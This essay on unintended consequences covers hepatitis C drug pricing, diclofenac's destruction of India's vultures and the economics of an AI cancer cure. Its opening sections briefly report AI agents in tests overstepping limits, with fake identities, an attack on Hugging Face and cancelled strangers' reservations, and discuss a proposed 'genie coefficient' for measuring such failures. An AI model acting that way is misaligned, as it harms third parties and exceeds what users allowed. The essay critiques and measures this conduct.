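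Current models are literal-minded only some of the time. They usually understand the unstated part of a request and often respect it, but they can disregard it when given a demanding objective or an impossible task. This makes them harder to predict than a system that always takes requests literally. A company that watches an agent pay refunds for a month may overestimate how well it can predict what the agent will do when it is about to miss its target.

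### Rules about side effects

Developers' rules for how their models should behave already cover much of this. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, agents should work within a scope the user has agreed to and take special care over side effects the user did not intend. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards that a user would take for granted.

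These rules are meant to fill the gaps in an incomplete contract. They would clearly rule out the fake identities and the attack on Hugging Face. The July incidents therefore happened because the models did not follow the rules, and better wording might have made little difference. The tests also removed some of the protections that the public products have. The rules are less clear about buying up laboratories, because a user's approval puts the purchase within the agreed scope.

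### The genie coefficient

Many scores measure how much AI agents can do, but few measure whether they do what people mean. Barath Raghavan and Schneier have proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure this, which *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* on Schneier on Security explains. It would measure the gap between what a reasonable person would take a user's request to mean and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

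The proposal distinguishes two ways an agent can go wrong. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request, such as by buying a coffee plantation for somebody who wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but harms other people in the process, such as by hacking an airline to book a seat. The agent that cancelled other people's gym reservations was a golem. Neither category includes mere wrong answers or misbehaviour caused by an outsider who tricks the agent.

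To measure this, testers would give agents realistic tasks in a sealed copy of a real system. Each task would contain a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. The testers would run the same model with different tools and different degrees of freedom, because a model that can only write text can't cancel a reservation. They would also have to check that the agent completes the tasks it can, or it could earn a perfect score by refusing everything or endlessly asking questions.

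Schneier on Security recommends weighting failures by the harm they would cause. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks, one agent makes 20 harmless but irritating purchases, each weighted 1, and another deletes a single company's database, weighted 500. The second agent has fewer failures, 1 against 20, but the first does far better once they are weighted, with a total of 20 against 500. The result depends on who sets the weights and whose losses they include.

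The proposal has no formula or results yet, and according to the article, its first versions would be crude. The reasonable-person standard should work well for fake identities and hacked airlines, which almost everybody would reject. It is less useful when a reasonable user might welcome a plan that leaves other people worse off, as with the laboratories.

The coefficient also leaves out the effects of success, because it measures how an agent carries out a request. An agent that found a cure through ordinary trials, with everyone's consent and no shortcuts, would get a perfect score even if the cure left many clinics without patients.

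## Two medicines that worked and what followed

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver, and a short course of pills now cures nearly everyone who takes it. In the 1990s, Indian farmers began giving sick cattle diclofenac, a painkiller that works within minutes. No AI took part in either case, and both medicines did what people wanted. But the hepatitis C cure cost so much that public programmes made most patients wait for it, and diclofenac killed nearly all of India's vultures, which probably led to many human deaths. Simple arithmetic was enough to foresee the strain on budgets, but the vulture deaths depended on a toxic effect that nobody had tested for.

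### A cure at $1,000 a pill

The older treatment for hepatitis C relied on interferon, whose side effects many people couldn't tolerate. Doctors told patients to wait until they were very sick or a better drug appeared, a practice known as "warehousing". When the Californian company Gilead Sciences began selling sofosbuvir as Sovaldi at the end of 2013, patients were already waiting for it. Many still had to take some interferon with it, but Gilead soon added Harvoni, which needs only one pill a day. Drugs of this type cure more than 95 per cent of cases, in as little as eight weeks, according to *Less Than 25 Percent of Medicaid Beneficiaries With Hepatitis C Received Treatment Within 6 Months* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

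Sovaldi's US list price was $1,000 a pill, or $84,000 a course, and Harvoni's was $94,500 a course (Los Angeles Times, *Report says Sovaldi drug maker Gilead was focused on profits, not patients*, 2015). More than 700,000 people with hepatitis C were on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes (Fortune, 2015). Treating all of them at Sovaldi's list price would have cost about $59 billion. In 2014 Medicaid spent more than $1 billion on the drug and treated less than 2.4 per cent of its infected patients (press release reprinted in Intellectual Property Watch, *US Congressional Study Finds Excessive Profit-Seeking In USD84K Hepatitis Drug Sovaldi*, 2015). At roughly $60,000 per patient, even after some discounts, the programme could afford to cure only a small fraction of the people who needed it.

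At least 27 states rationed the drug by covering it only for the sickest patients. In Louisiana, one of the poorer states, Medicaid required advanced scarring of the liver, at least 12 months of sobriety and a prescription from a specialist, according to *Eliminating Hepatitis C in Louisiana* (2020), a case study from the US health department (HHS). Nikole McArthur, a Medicaid patient there, said she had always heard that she couldn't get treatment before stage 4 of the disease. "At stage 4, you're dying," she told an audience in New Orleans, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2019) reported.

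Prisons did even less. In 2015 Louisiana reported 1,962 prisoners with hepatitis C and was treating 0.5 per cent of them, about ten people. Ten prisoners died of complications in 2017 and 2018, according to Prison Legal News' *Louisiana Enters Subscription Model Contract HCV Treatment*.

Much of the $84,000 was only a price effect, a transfer from taxpayers and insurers to Gilead. The loss to society came from people going without treatment. Their livers got worse while they waited, and they could infect others, which imposed an externality on people who had no say in the price.

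### What Gilead expected

In 2015 two members of the Senate Finance Committee, the Democrat Ron Wyden and the Republican Chuck Grassley, published the results of an 18-month investigation into how Gilead had set the price. Their staff read 20,000 pages of internal company documents, according to *Wyden-Grassley Sovaldi Investigation Finds Revenue-Driven Pricing Strategy Behind $84,000 Hepatitis Drug* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2015).

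They concluded that Gilead had aimed to maximise revenue even though its own analysis showed that a lower price would let more patients get treatment. The company spent eight months choosing the price and considered how high it could go without provoking public outrage or a congressional inquiry. It had paid billions of dollars for the firm that developed sofosbuvir, but earning this back was not a key consideration. When states asked for help, Gilead offered their Medicaid programmes an extra discount of around 10 per cent if they dropped all restrictions on access. Many states would still have faced hard choices elsewhere in their budgets.

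The investigators also found that Gilead had underestimated how many people would get the drug, how much this would cost insurers and governments, and how strongly they would react. Gilead disagreed with the report and told Healio (2016) that it had looked for a price that insurers would accept with as few restrictions on patients as possible.

Wyden and Grassley warned that new treatments for cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease could have the same effect, as reported in PBS's *Maker of $1,000 hepatitis C pill was focused on profits, not patients* (2015).

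### Why sales fell

A company that sells a cure loses a customer each time the drug works. In the first nine months of 2015, Gilead sold $10.1 billion worth of Sovaldi and Harvoni in the United States. Use of this type of drug peaked that year at 185,677 courses for US patients and had fallen 63 per cent to 68,523 by 2025, according to a study by Sanjay Kishore and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Direct-Acting Antiviral Prescribing for Hep C Peaked in 2015, Then Declined* (2026). Prices also fell after a rival, AbbVie, launched a similarly effective drug and won an exclusive deal with a large buyer. Gilead then gave other buyers discounts that industry sources put at about 40 per cent. Selling far fewer courses at lower prices must have greatly reduced the makers' income.

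Sales fell only partly because patients had been cured. The number of Americans with hepatitis C has not fallen in recent years and may have risen, according to Technology Networks' *Declining Treatment Rates Threaten Hepatitis C Elimination*. Experts think eliminating the disease would take about 260,000 courses of treatment a year, nearly four times the number in 2025. New infections almost doubled between 2015 and 2023, partly because of the opioid crisis, since the virus often spreads through drug use.

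The patients also changed. In 2015 commercial insurance and Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, covered more than 80 per cent of courses. By 2025 Medicaid had the largest share, and the proportion of patients under 40 had risen from 5.4 to 28.9 per cent. This suggests that many older people with good insurance were cured and no longer needed treatment, while the virus kept spreading among younger and poorer people who were harder to reach.

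### One state's budget

In 2019 Louisiana estimated that 39,000 of its Medicaid patients and prisoners had hepatitis C. It had treated about 1,100 people the year before (KPEL, *Louisiana reaches 'Netflix model' deal to tackle hepatitis C*). At that rate, treating them all would have taken about 35 years, even if nobody else caught the virus. The state's health department estimated that treating them all at the usual price per patient would cost about $760 million, according to the Associated Press (2019).

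That works out at around $19,500 each, far less than the 2013 list price, because cheaper drugs had arrived by then. It is hard to be more exact. AJMC's *Louisiana Chooses Asegua to Partner for Netflix Subscription Model for HCV Treatment* reports that the state spent $35 million on about 1,000 patients in 2018, before undisclosed rebates, while Prison Legal News puts the yearly total at nearly $60 million. If the higher figure is right, the state would have needed about 13 years of its hepatitis C drug budget.

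Louisiana then changed how it paid. In July 2019 it began a five-year contract with Asegua, a subsidiary of Gilead, for a generic version of a newer drug that also contains sofosbuvir. Medicaid pays for each course until its spending on the drug for the year reaches a cap, and after that the company refunds the full price of every further course. Prison Legal News gives the cap as $58 million a year, or $290 million over the contract. If a course costs $19,500, the state reaches the cap after about 3,000 patients.

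| Way of paying | Cost of treating 39,000 people | People treated for $290 million |
|---|---|---|
| List price of 2013, $84,000 each | $3.3 billion | about 3,450 |
| Louisiana's 2019 estimate, about $19,500 each | $760 million | about 14,900 |
| Flat fee | $290 million | as many as the state can find and treat |

The state aimed to treat 31,000 people by the end of 2024, which would bring the cost down to about $9,400 each.

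A drug company might accept such an offer because the winner shuts out its competitors. At least three companies were making hepatitis C drugs by then, and the contract guaranteed one of them a steady income from Louisiana. Route Fifty's *How This State Is Using a 'Netflix Model' to Treat More People for Hepatitis C* (2019) adds that the state might end up paying more for fewer courses as cases declined. The fee therefore also protects the company's income as cures reduce the number of patients who need the drug.

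The contract also gave officials a reason to look for patients. Until 2019, every infected person they found added to the bill, but under the flat fee another patient costs the state essentially nothing, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Louisiana's Deal for Hepatitis C Drugs May Serve as Model* (2024). Medicaid gave health workers a list of 6,500 diagnosed people who had been refused treatment or had no record of receiving it, and the state planned to hire coordinators to call them. The state also began offering every prisoner a test on arrival and on release.

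Two studies have estimated the contract's effect on prescriptions. Auty, Shafer and Griffith (2021), in *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models and Implications for Access to Hepatitis C Medications*, estimated what would have happened without the contract by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that matches Louisiana's earlier prescriptions as closely as possible. They found a relative increase of 534 per cent, according to Open Minds' *Louisiana Medicaid's Subscription-Based Payment Model For Hepatitis C Medications*. James Flynn, Bethany Lemont and Barton Willage estimated a smaller increase of 211 per cent in 2019 and 270 per cent in 2020, which shrank to 96 per cent by 2022. One would expect a decline as the state runs out of patients who are easy to find.

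NBER's *Prescription Access and Public Health Outcomes* (2025), a summary of the second study, reports that Louisiana treated over 30,000 people in four years, about two-thirds of those thought to have the virus. Deaths from hepatitis C fell by more than 11 per cent, or by over 300, and liver transplants fell by 27 per cent. These gains can't all be credited to the flat fee, because Louisiana dropped its restrictions and trained more doctors at about the same time. But those restrictions existed to save money, and the state could hardly have dropped them for everyone while paying for each patient.

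Patients also face obstacles other than money. HHS OIG identified about 230,000 Medicaid patients who had hepatitis C in 2023, and only 23 per cent received treatment within six months of their test, although every state's programme covered the drugs. Spending more on treatment would probably save money eventually. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation, calculated that raising Medicaid treatment rates by 10 per cent would save the federal government $700 million over ten years. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, unveiled a bill to treat millions of Americans (Roll Call, *Bipartisan bill to eliminate hepatitis C unveiled in House*, 2026).

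### How a painkiller killed the vultures

India has over 500 million livestock, more than any other country. Hindus don't eat cows, and Muslims don't eat animals that weren't slaughtered according to halal rules, so farmers historically left dead cattle to the vultures, of which there may have been more than 50 million. Vultures can eat a whole cow within 40 minutes, and their stomach acid is strong enough to kill most of the bacteria in rotting meat.

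*The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) describes how the drug diclofenac reached India's vultures. Diclofenac had been a common human medicine since 1973. When a patent held by Novartis expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began selling cheap copies, and by 1996 the price of the injectable form had fallen by more than half. Farmers began using it widely on cattle in 1994. Some of the cattle died with traces of the drug in their bodies, and vultures ate them.

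In 1984 ornithologists counted 353 nesting pairs of vultures in Keoladeo National Park, outside Delhi, and in 1996 they found only half as many. Across India the number of vultures fell by over 95 per cent within a few years, the fastest decline of any bird species on record. People suspected a new disease, pesticides or even deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

In 2004, *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*, a paper in *Nature* by Oaks and colleagues, explained the deaths. As Frank and Sudarshan describe the finding, even small residues of the drug in a carcass cause kidney failure in several species of vulture, and the birds die within weeks of eating it. Diclofenac doesn't harm people or cattle at normal doses, so during a decade of use on farms, the only sign of the danger was the vultures' decline.

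Without vultures, people had to dispose of carcasses some other way. A farmer can bury a cow deep in the ground, but that takes a lot of work, which he has to pay for himself. If he leaves the body at a dump on the edge of town or throws it in a river, most of the harm falls on other people. This is an ordinary externality, but it had caused much less trouble while the vultures were cleaning up for free.

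Dogs and rats also eat dead cattle, though much less thoroughly, and they had more food once the vultures were gone. Both can spread disease, and dogs are a major source of rabies in India. Bacteria from rotting carcasses can also get into rivers and drinking water.

### Estimating the human deaths

Frank and Sudarshan had no experiment to draw on, so they used maps of where the affected species lived to separate districts that suited vultures well from those that suited them badly, and compared how death rates changed in the two groups. For example, if the rate rose by 0.6 deaths per 1,000 people in the districts that suited vultures well and by 0.1 in the others, they would attribute the difference of 0.5 to the loss of the birds. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the vultures had survived.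 The rates did move together from 1988 to 1993, which makes the assumption more plausible.

Frank and Sudarshan had complete records from 153 districts. In their preferred estimate, the loss of the vultures added 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people a year between 2000 and 2005, equal to 4.7 per cent of the earlier national death rate. The standard error is 0.16, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.79.

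They estimate 104,386 extra deaths a year among 430 million people. This total is best treated as approximate, because a rate of 0.48 deaths per 1,000 would give about twice as many in a population of that size. They then multiply the deaths by $665,000, an estimate of the value of preventing one death in India, to get $69.4 billion a year. This figure allows the deaths to be compared with other things a government might spend money to prevent, and is not an amount that anyone was billed.

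The result depends partly on the statistical model and on which districts are included. The estimate is 1.26 deaths per 1,000 without allowing for each state's own trend in recorded deaths. When Frank and Sudarshan include up to 324 districts, many with incomplete records, and allow for differences between states, the estimates drop to between 0.16 and 0.26 and are too imprecise to rule out zero. In areas the census classes as urban, the larger sample still shows a clear rise of just over 0.6. That fits their explanation, since carcass dumps are often on the edges of towns and disease spreads faster where people live close together.

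The official registers also miss about half of all deaths. This would matter if recording had improved faster in the vulture districts than elsewhere, and the model allows for state trends partly to correct for that. Livestock numbers provide another check, because districts with many cattle should have suffered more if uneaten carcasses were to blame. In most versions of the calculation they did, but the difference becomes too small to be sure of when the model allows for any changes specific to a given state and year.

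The study's evidence that death rates rose because the vultures disappeared is reasonably strong, but its evidence on how much dogs or dirty water contributed is weaker. Districts that suited vultures had more stray dogs, but the first count was in 2012, so dogs may have been more numerous there all along. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, though only national figures exist. In urban areas of the vulture districts, faecal bacteria in water samples more than doubled and dissolved oxygen fell, as one would expect if people were dumping carcasses in the water, but the monitoring stations reported irregularly.

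Replacing the vultures would have been expensive but well worth it. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that incinerators for dead cows alone would cost about $768 million a year, around 1 per cent of the damage they calculate from the vultures' decline. Even in 2020 very few cities had incinerators. A modern one in Delhi stood idle for years because people had to bring carcasses to it, whereas vultures find carcasses on their own.

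### Ignorance, error and neglect

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why actions so often have results that nobody expected. His essay, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, identifies several causes, three of which bear on these medicines. The first is ignorance, when people lack the knowledge to predict the result. The second is error, when they have enough information but draw the wrong conclusion, for instance by assuming that what happened last time will happen again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they don't consider what else their action will do.

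Ignorance had little to do with the strain on budgets, because governments could multiply the public price by the number of people with the virus, which they roughly knew. Gilead made an error in Merton's sense when it underestimated the cost to insurers. A state that based its 2014 budget on its 2012 spending would have made the same kind of error, because warehousing had kept spending low that year.

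If the Senate investigators are right, rationing doesn't fit any of Merton's causes very well. Gilead knew that a lower price would let more people get treatment, and it considered public anger as well as its sales. It anticipated the harm to patients but gave it too little weight to change the price.

Diclofenac is the clearest case of ignorance, since nobody knew that it damaged vultures' kidneys until ten years after farmers began using it. Neglect may have contributed, because somebody could have tested the drug on vultures before it was approved for cattle. Whether that was a serious failing depends on how obvious the test would have seemed in 1993. Merton pointed out that gathering knowledge takes time and effort, and that people who tried to find out everything before acting would never act.

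A better forecaster would remove most errors, and would have warned the states about their drug budgets. Ignorance is harder to remove, because calculation cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded. Someone who had read everything about diclofenac in 1993 would have found that it was safe for people and cattle, but would probably have had to test it on vultures to learn that it killed them.

A good forecaster could still have worked out which experiment to run. People already knew that vultures ate most of India's dead cattle and that no other animal did the job nearly as well. Anything in the meat that poisoned vultures was therefore likely to cause trouble, even if nobody could say how much. Frank and Sudarshan suggest testing new chemicals on at least the keystone species, which the rest of an ecosystem depends on. If one new farm drug in 1,000 had a hidden effect as costly as this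 one (an invented rate), a test that reliably caught it would be worth up to $69 million per drug tested, counting just one year of damage.

Forecasting helps least when a system's objective leaves out the harm. A literal-minded system that scored only pain relief in cattle would recommend diclofenac no matter how many human deaths it predicted, unless a rule excluded the drug.

India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, two years after the cause of the vultures' deaths became known. Surveys up to 2018 still found farmers using it illegally, often by buying doses meant for people. The government has since banned several other painkillers that poison vultures, but undercover buyers continue to find the banned drugs in pharmacies, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying* (2024). The birds have not recovered. Even without these drugs,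 they could not recover quickly, because they start to breed at five years old and lay only one or two eggs a year.

Farmers have understandable reasons to prefer diclofenac. The main alternative, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes around four hours to work instead of 15 minutes. A farmer whose cow is in pain benefits directly from the faster drug, and his choice for one cow makes almost no difference to whether the vultures come back.

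## If an AI cured most cancers within ten years

The hepatitis C drugs cure one infection. People who run AI companies hope for much more, and some of them have given dates.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei guessed that "powerful AI", which he pictures as a country of geniuses in a data centre, would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of being built. Amodei runs Anthropic and was lead author on the 2016 paper about the robot and the vase. He thought deaths from cancer and new cases might both fall by 95 per cent or more, though some rare types would probably persist. He warned that any of this could easily be wrong.

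Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, has gone further. When asked whether AI could end all disease, he said it was "within reach", perhaps in the next decade or so, according to Business Today's *AI could kill all disease in just 10 years* (2025). In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of DeepMind, partly to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. In his message to staff, included in Pichai and Hassabis's post *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that it was time for AI to prove its value and that he could think of no better way than to "help finally cure diseases like cancer".

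Amodei now words his prediction more carefully, but he hasn't dropped it. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes him as writing in 2026 that the promise is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on it. He also wants regulators to prepare for drugs that suddenly work very well.

### Whether intelligence is what's missing

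Emilia Javorsky is a doctor and researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) compares the promised AI systems to genies. She argues that scientists lack good data, the disease is extremely complicated, and companies and funders often have the wrong incentives, and that these problems hold up new cancer treatments more than a lack of intelligence does. For example, nobody earns much by testing a drug whose patent has expired, however promising it looks.

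She points out that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has hardly grown. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When he fell ill, about 20 per cent of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later 21.9 per cent did.

The doubling of medical knowledge is weaker evidence than it seems, because a very capable machine would arguably be most useful for working through more papers than any human could read. Survival from one cancer is also a poor guide to the rest, and Amodei notes that the overall death rate from cancer has fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades. But, as Javorsky argues, that progress has been slow despite a huge increase in the number of scientists and papers.

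Amodei agrees that cells and animals grow at their own pace, that good data is scarce, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But he thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. For example, biologists knew from the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If a cleverer person could have seen this in 1990, the limit was intelligence, and AI might make such discoveries ten times as fast. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

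Transformer gives a reason to doubt that AI will do for cancer what Hassabis's program, AlphaFold, did for proteins. AlphaFold learned from a large, clean public database of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. No such database exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers can't even watch a single tumour cell evolve in detail, because measuring what is inside the cell kills it.

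The disagreement is easiest to check in drug trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any effect takes a huge number of patients. The usual formula for comparing two groups supports his reasoning. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between survival rates p and q, each group needs about 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² patients. A trial of a drug that raises survival from 50 to 55 per cent needs about 1,560 patients in each group, while one for a drug that raises it from 50 to 90 per cent needs about 17.

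However, both trials take at least five years if they test whether patients are still free of cancer after five years. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, makes this objection in Transformer. A blood test that reliably predicted survival would shorten the wait, but someone would first have to show that its predictions were reliable, using trials that ran at the old pace.

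### AI-designed drugs so far

By October 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that has finished its trials and should get a decision in early 2027. But the head of research at Nimbus, which found the drug, objects to calling it the first AI drug because Nimbus combined machine learning with older methods of simulating chemistry.

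Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, has a better claim to the title, because AI suggested both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in those on a placebo. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026), which makes the drug, announced the first patient in the drug's final round of trials. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years if things go well.

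Neither of these is a cancer drug. Isomorphic Labs does work on cancer, and it reported positive laboratory results when it raised $5 billion in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It has now raised at least $7.7 billion without yet testing a drug in people, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection, Isomorphic's record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer's in the spotlight*.

About 70 per cent of all drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass the third, for an overall success rate of 6 or 7 per cent. According to *Must AI cure cancer?*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, Goldman Sachs estimated a rate of about 10 per cent for roughly 100 drugs that AI had helped to find. So few of these drugs have got through their final trials that the estimate must rely heavily on early ones. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are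 AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage may not last, and mentions an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get past an early trial.

Goldman also expects AI to cut about three years from drug development, which usually takes 10 to 15. A drug started today would then reach patients in 7 to 12 years, which leaves little time to cure most cancers by 2036. But Amodei's forecast period begins only once powerful AI exists, and the drugs now in late trials came from much older tools. Nimbus identified zasocitinib, for example, in 2020. Its record is little evidence of what current models could design, but it shows how long testing takes.

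### Why the average life gets only a few years longer

This section assumes that the cure arrives through ordinary trials and with everybody's consent, so the effects it describes result from the cure's success. US government life tables for 1999 to 2001 put the gain in life expectancy from eliminating cancer at roughly three years. That is much less than the one-fifth increase people often assume because cancer causes about a fifth of deaths.

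A *life table* takes an imaginary group of people and applies the chance of dying at each age until nobody is left. The one below starts with 1,000 people aged 50. The percentages are invented, and for simplicity everybody dies before 100.

| Age | Chance of dying of cancer in the next ten years | Chance of dying of something else | Alive at this age now | Alive at this age after the cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
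| 50 | 2% | 4% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 941 | 960 |
| 70 | 10% | 25% | 804 | 864 |
| 80 | 15% | 60% | 543 | 648 |
| 90 | 15% | 100% | 185 | 259 |

Before the cure, 941 of 1,000 people (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.96) survive both cancer and other causes of death to reach 60. After the cure, only the other causes remain, and 960 reach 60. If deaths are spread evenly over each decade, the average age at death rises from 79.7 to 82.3, a gain of 2.6 years.

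The gain is small because cancer mostly kills people at ages when something else would soon kill them. With the cure, 105 more people reach 80, but 63 of them die of other causes before they reach 90.

The average of 2.6 years also understates how much the cure matters to the people who need it. Without the cure, cancer kills about 205 of the 1,000 people in this example. Those people gain more than 12 years each, and the other 795 gain nothing.

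The calculation assumes that someone saved from cancer is otherwise as healthy as anyone else of the same age. This is probably too optimistic for smokers, because smoking damages the heart as well as causing lung cancer. But if AI also cured heart disease, the total gain would be larger than the sum of the two separate gains, because a person saved from one disease would not then die of the other. Amodei thinks lifespans might double, but that would require slowing ageing itself.

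### Pensions and insurance

A retired person with a pension of $20,000 a year who expects to live for another 20 years can expect to receive $400,000. If she expects to live for 22, the total rises by 10 per cent to $440,000. The increase in today's money is smaller, about 7 per cent at an interest rate of 3 per cent, because the extra payments come last and the pension fund can earn interest on the money until then. That is still a serious problem for a fund that had exactly enough before.

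Amodei, by contrast, thinks the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the US public programmes for pensions and older people's health care, are likely to improve radically because there will be more people of working age for each retired person. But a cancer cure alone would mainly add pensioners unless people retired later, because about nine-tenths of the extra years in the life table come after the age of 65.

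His argument works better for all the changes he predicts together, since people who age more slowly could also work longer. He adds that raising annual economic growth by even half a percentage point would transform the programmes' finances. This is plausible, because after 20 years the economy would be about 10 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, roughly enough to pay for the extra two years of pension in the example if pensions don't rise with wages. But the extra growth would have to come from AI's effects on the rest of the economy.

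Insurance companies could lose or gain, depending on what they sell. *Annuities*, which pay a fixed sum every year until the customer dies, would cost them more. Life insurance would cost them less, because they would collect premiums for longer and pay out later. At 3 per cent interest, paying a family $100,000 two years later saves the insurer about 6 per cent in today's money. A company that sells both would come out roughly even, while one that sells only annuities might fail.

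### The businesses that treat cancer

The US National Cancer Institute put national spending on cancer care at about $209 billion in 2020. Much of this money is somebody's income. The drug company Merck, for example, made $29.5 billion of its $64.2 billion in 2024 sales from its cancer drug Keytruda. A cheap cure from another company would wipe out most of Keytruda's sales. Merck's shareholders already expect to lose a good part of those sales when the drug's main US patent expires in 2028, so a cure in 2036 would hurt them less than the 2024 figures suggest.

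Hospitals would lose income from chemotherapy, radiotherapy and cancer surgery but gain other kinds of work. In the life table, the average life gets only 2.6 years longer, but the number of years that people live beyond 80 rises by 28 per cent. If people over 80 still need as much help as they do now, demand for dementia care, hip replacements and nursing homes would eventually rise by about the same percentage.

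Some cancer staff could move to other kinds of care. Cancer nurses already know most of what they need to look after other frail people, but a radiotherapy specialist may have spent ten years learning skills that nobody needs any more. Patients who recover before retirement could go back to work, and so could relatives who had stayed at home to care for them.

Adding up everyone's losses would give an absurdly high cost, because so much of the money simply goes to someone else.

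| Change | Who loses money | Who gains it | What society could actually lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions last longer | Taxpayers, employers and pension funds | Pensioners | Projects and services that governments or firms cut in a hurry |
| Old cancer drugs stop selling | Drug companies and their shareholders | Patients, insurers and taxpayers | Useful research that the companies can no longer fund |
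| Cancer clinics empty | Owners and staff | Whoever used to pay the bills | Work that staff and equipment could have done while they stand idle |
| More people need dementia care | Families and public programmes | Care homes and their staff | Treatment that others miss because there are too few carers |

The last row differs from the others because caring for more old people takes up working hours, whoever pays for them. These people are alive to need care because of the cure, so it would be odd to count this as damage the cure has done. But other patients may lose out on treatment if the health system fails to train enough staff.

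An expensive new cure could also strain budgets, as the hepatitis C drugs did. Its price would depend largely on who owned the patents.

### What a cure would be worth

In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), the University of Chicago economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that permanently cutting US cancer deaths by 1 per cent would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. A complete cure would be worth about $50 trillion, several times the annual output of the US economy at the time.

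This estimate is based on what people give up to avoid small risks of dying. Like the value put on the deaths in India, it is not money that anybody would receive. Suppose that workers in a slightly dangerous job want an extra $600 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Among 10,000 such workers, the added risk would cause one expected death, and their extra pay would total $6 million. Economists use that total as the value of preventing one death. The method is less reliable for something as big as curing cancer, because nobody has observed people choosing between a cure and half their income.

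Even so, the estimate would have to be far too high before the disruption outweighed the benefit. If 200,000 specialised workers sat idle for two years, when each could have produced $100,000 worth of care a year, $40 billion worth of care would be lost. If Murphy and Topel's figure were a hundred times too high, the cure would still be worth $500 billion, more than 12 times as much.

A cure could therefore bankrupt companies, empty hospital wards and upset public budgets for a decade, and still be one of the best things that ever happened. But a radiographer who loses her job receives none of the $50 trillion unless somebody decides to compensate her.

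It is harder to know whether a cure would raise income per person. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied the 1940s, when penicillin, new vaccines and the insecticide DDT suddenly reduced deaths from infections in much of the world. They compared countries that had suffered heavily from those infections with countries that had not. A 1 per cent rise in life expectancy came with a 1.7 to 2 per cent rise in population, but a much smaller rise in total production. They found no evidence that longer lives had raised income per person.

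A likely reason is that the extra people had to share the same land, buildings and machines. In a standard economic model with a fixed amount of equipment, production is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of two-thirds. Ten per cent more workers therefore produce only 6.6 per cent more (1.1^(2/3) = 1.066), so each person has about 3 per cent less. Production per person recovers as people build more equipment, except where farmland is the limit.

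David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink disputed the result in 2014. The countries whose health improved most had been the least healthy in 1940. Children who were often ill in 1940 may have become less productive adults by 1960, which would have held back those countries' economies for a reason unrelated to the new medicines. When Bloom and his colleagues accounted for each country's initial health, they no longer found evidence against a benefit.

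Acemoglu and Johnson replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Political Economy*. They tested for delayed effects, using data going back to 1900 and estimates of how much improved health raises individual earnings. They still found no positive effect on income per person.

The dispute matters less for a cancer cure than it might seem, because neither side's numbers can simply be applied to one. Penicillin and DDT saved large numbers of children, who grew up, looked for work and had children of their own. Cancer mostly kills people who have finished having children and often have stopped working, so a cure would increase the population much more slowly.

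Income per person is also a poor guide to whether people are better off. If 100 people earn an average of $50,000 and a cure saves the life of a 101st, who lives on a pension of $20,000, average income falls to about $49,700 even though nobody has become poorer.

### Ten years or a hundred

Cancer deaths have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by 18 per cent in ten years and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95 per cent. To fall by 95 per cent in ten years, they would have to drop by about 26 per cent every year, which would give people much less time to adjust.

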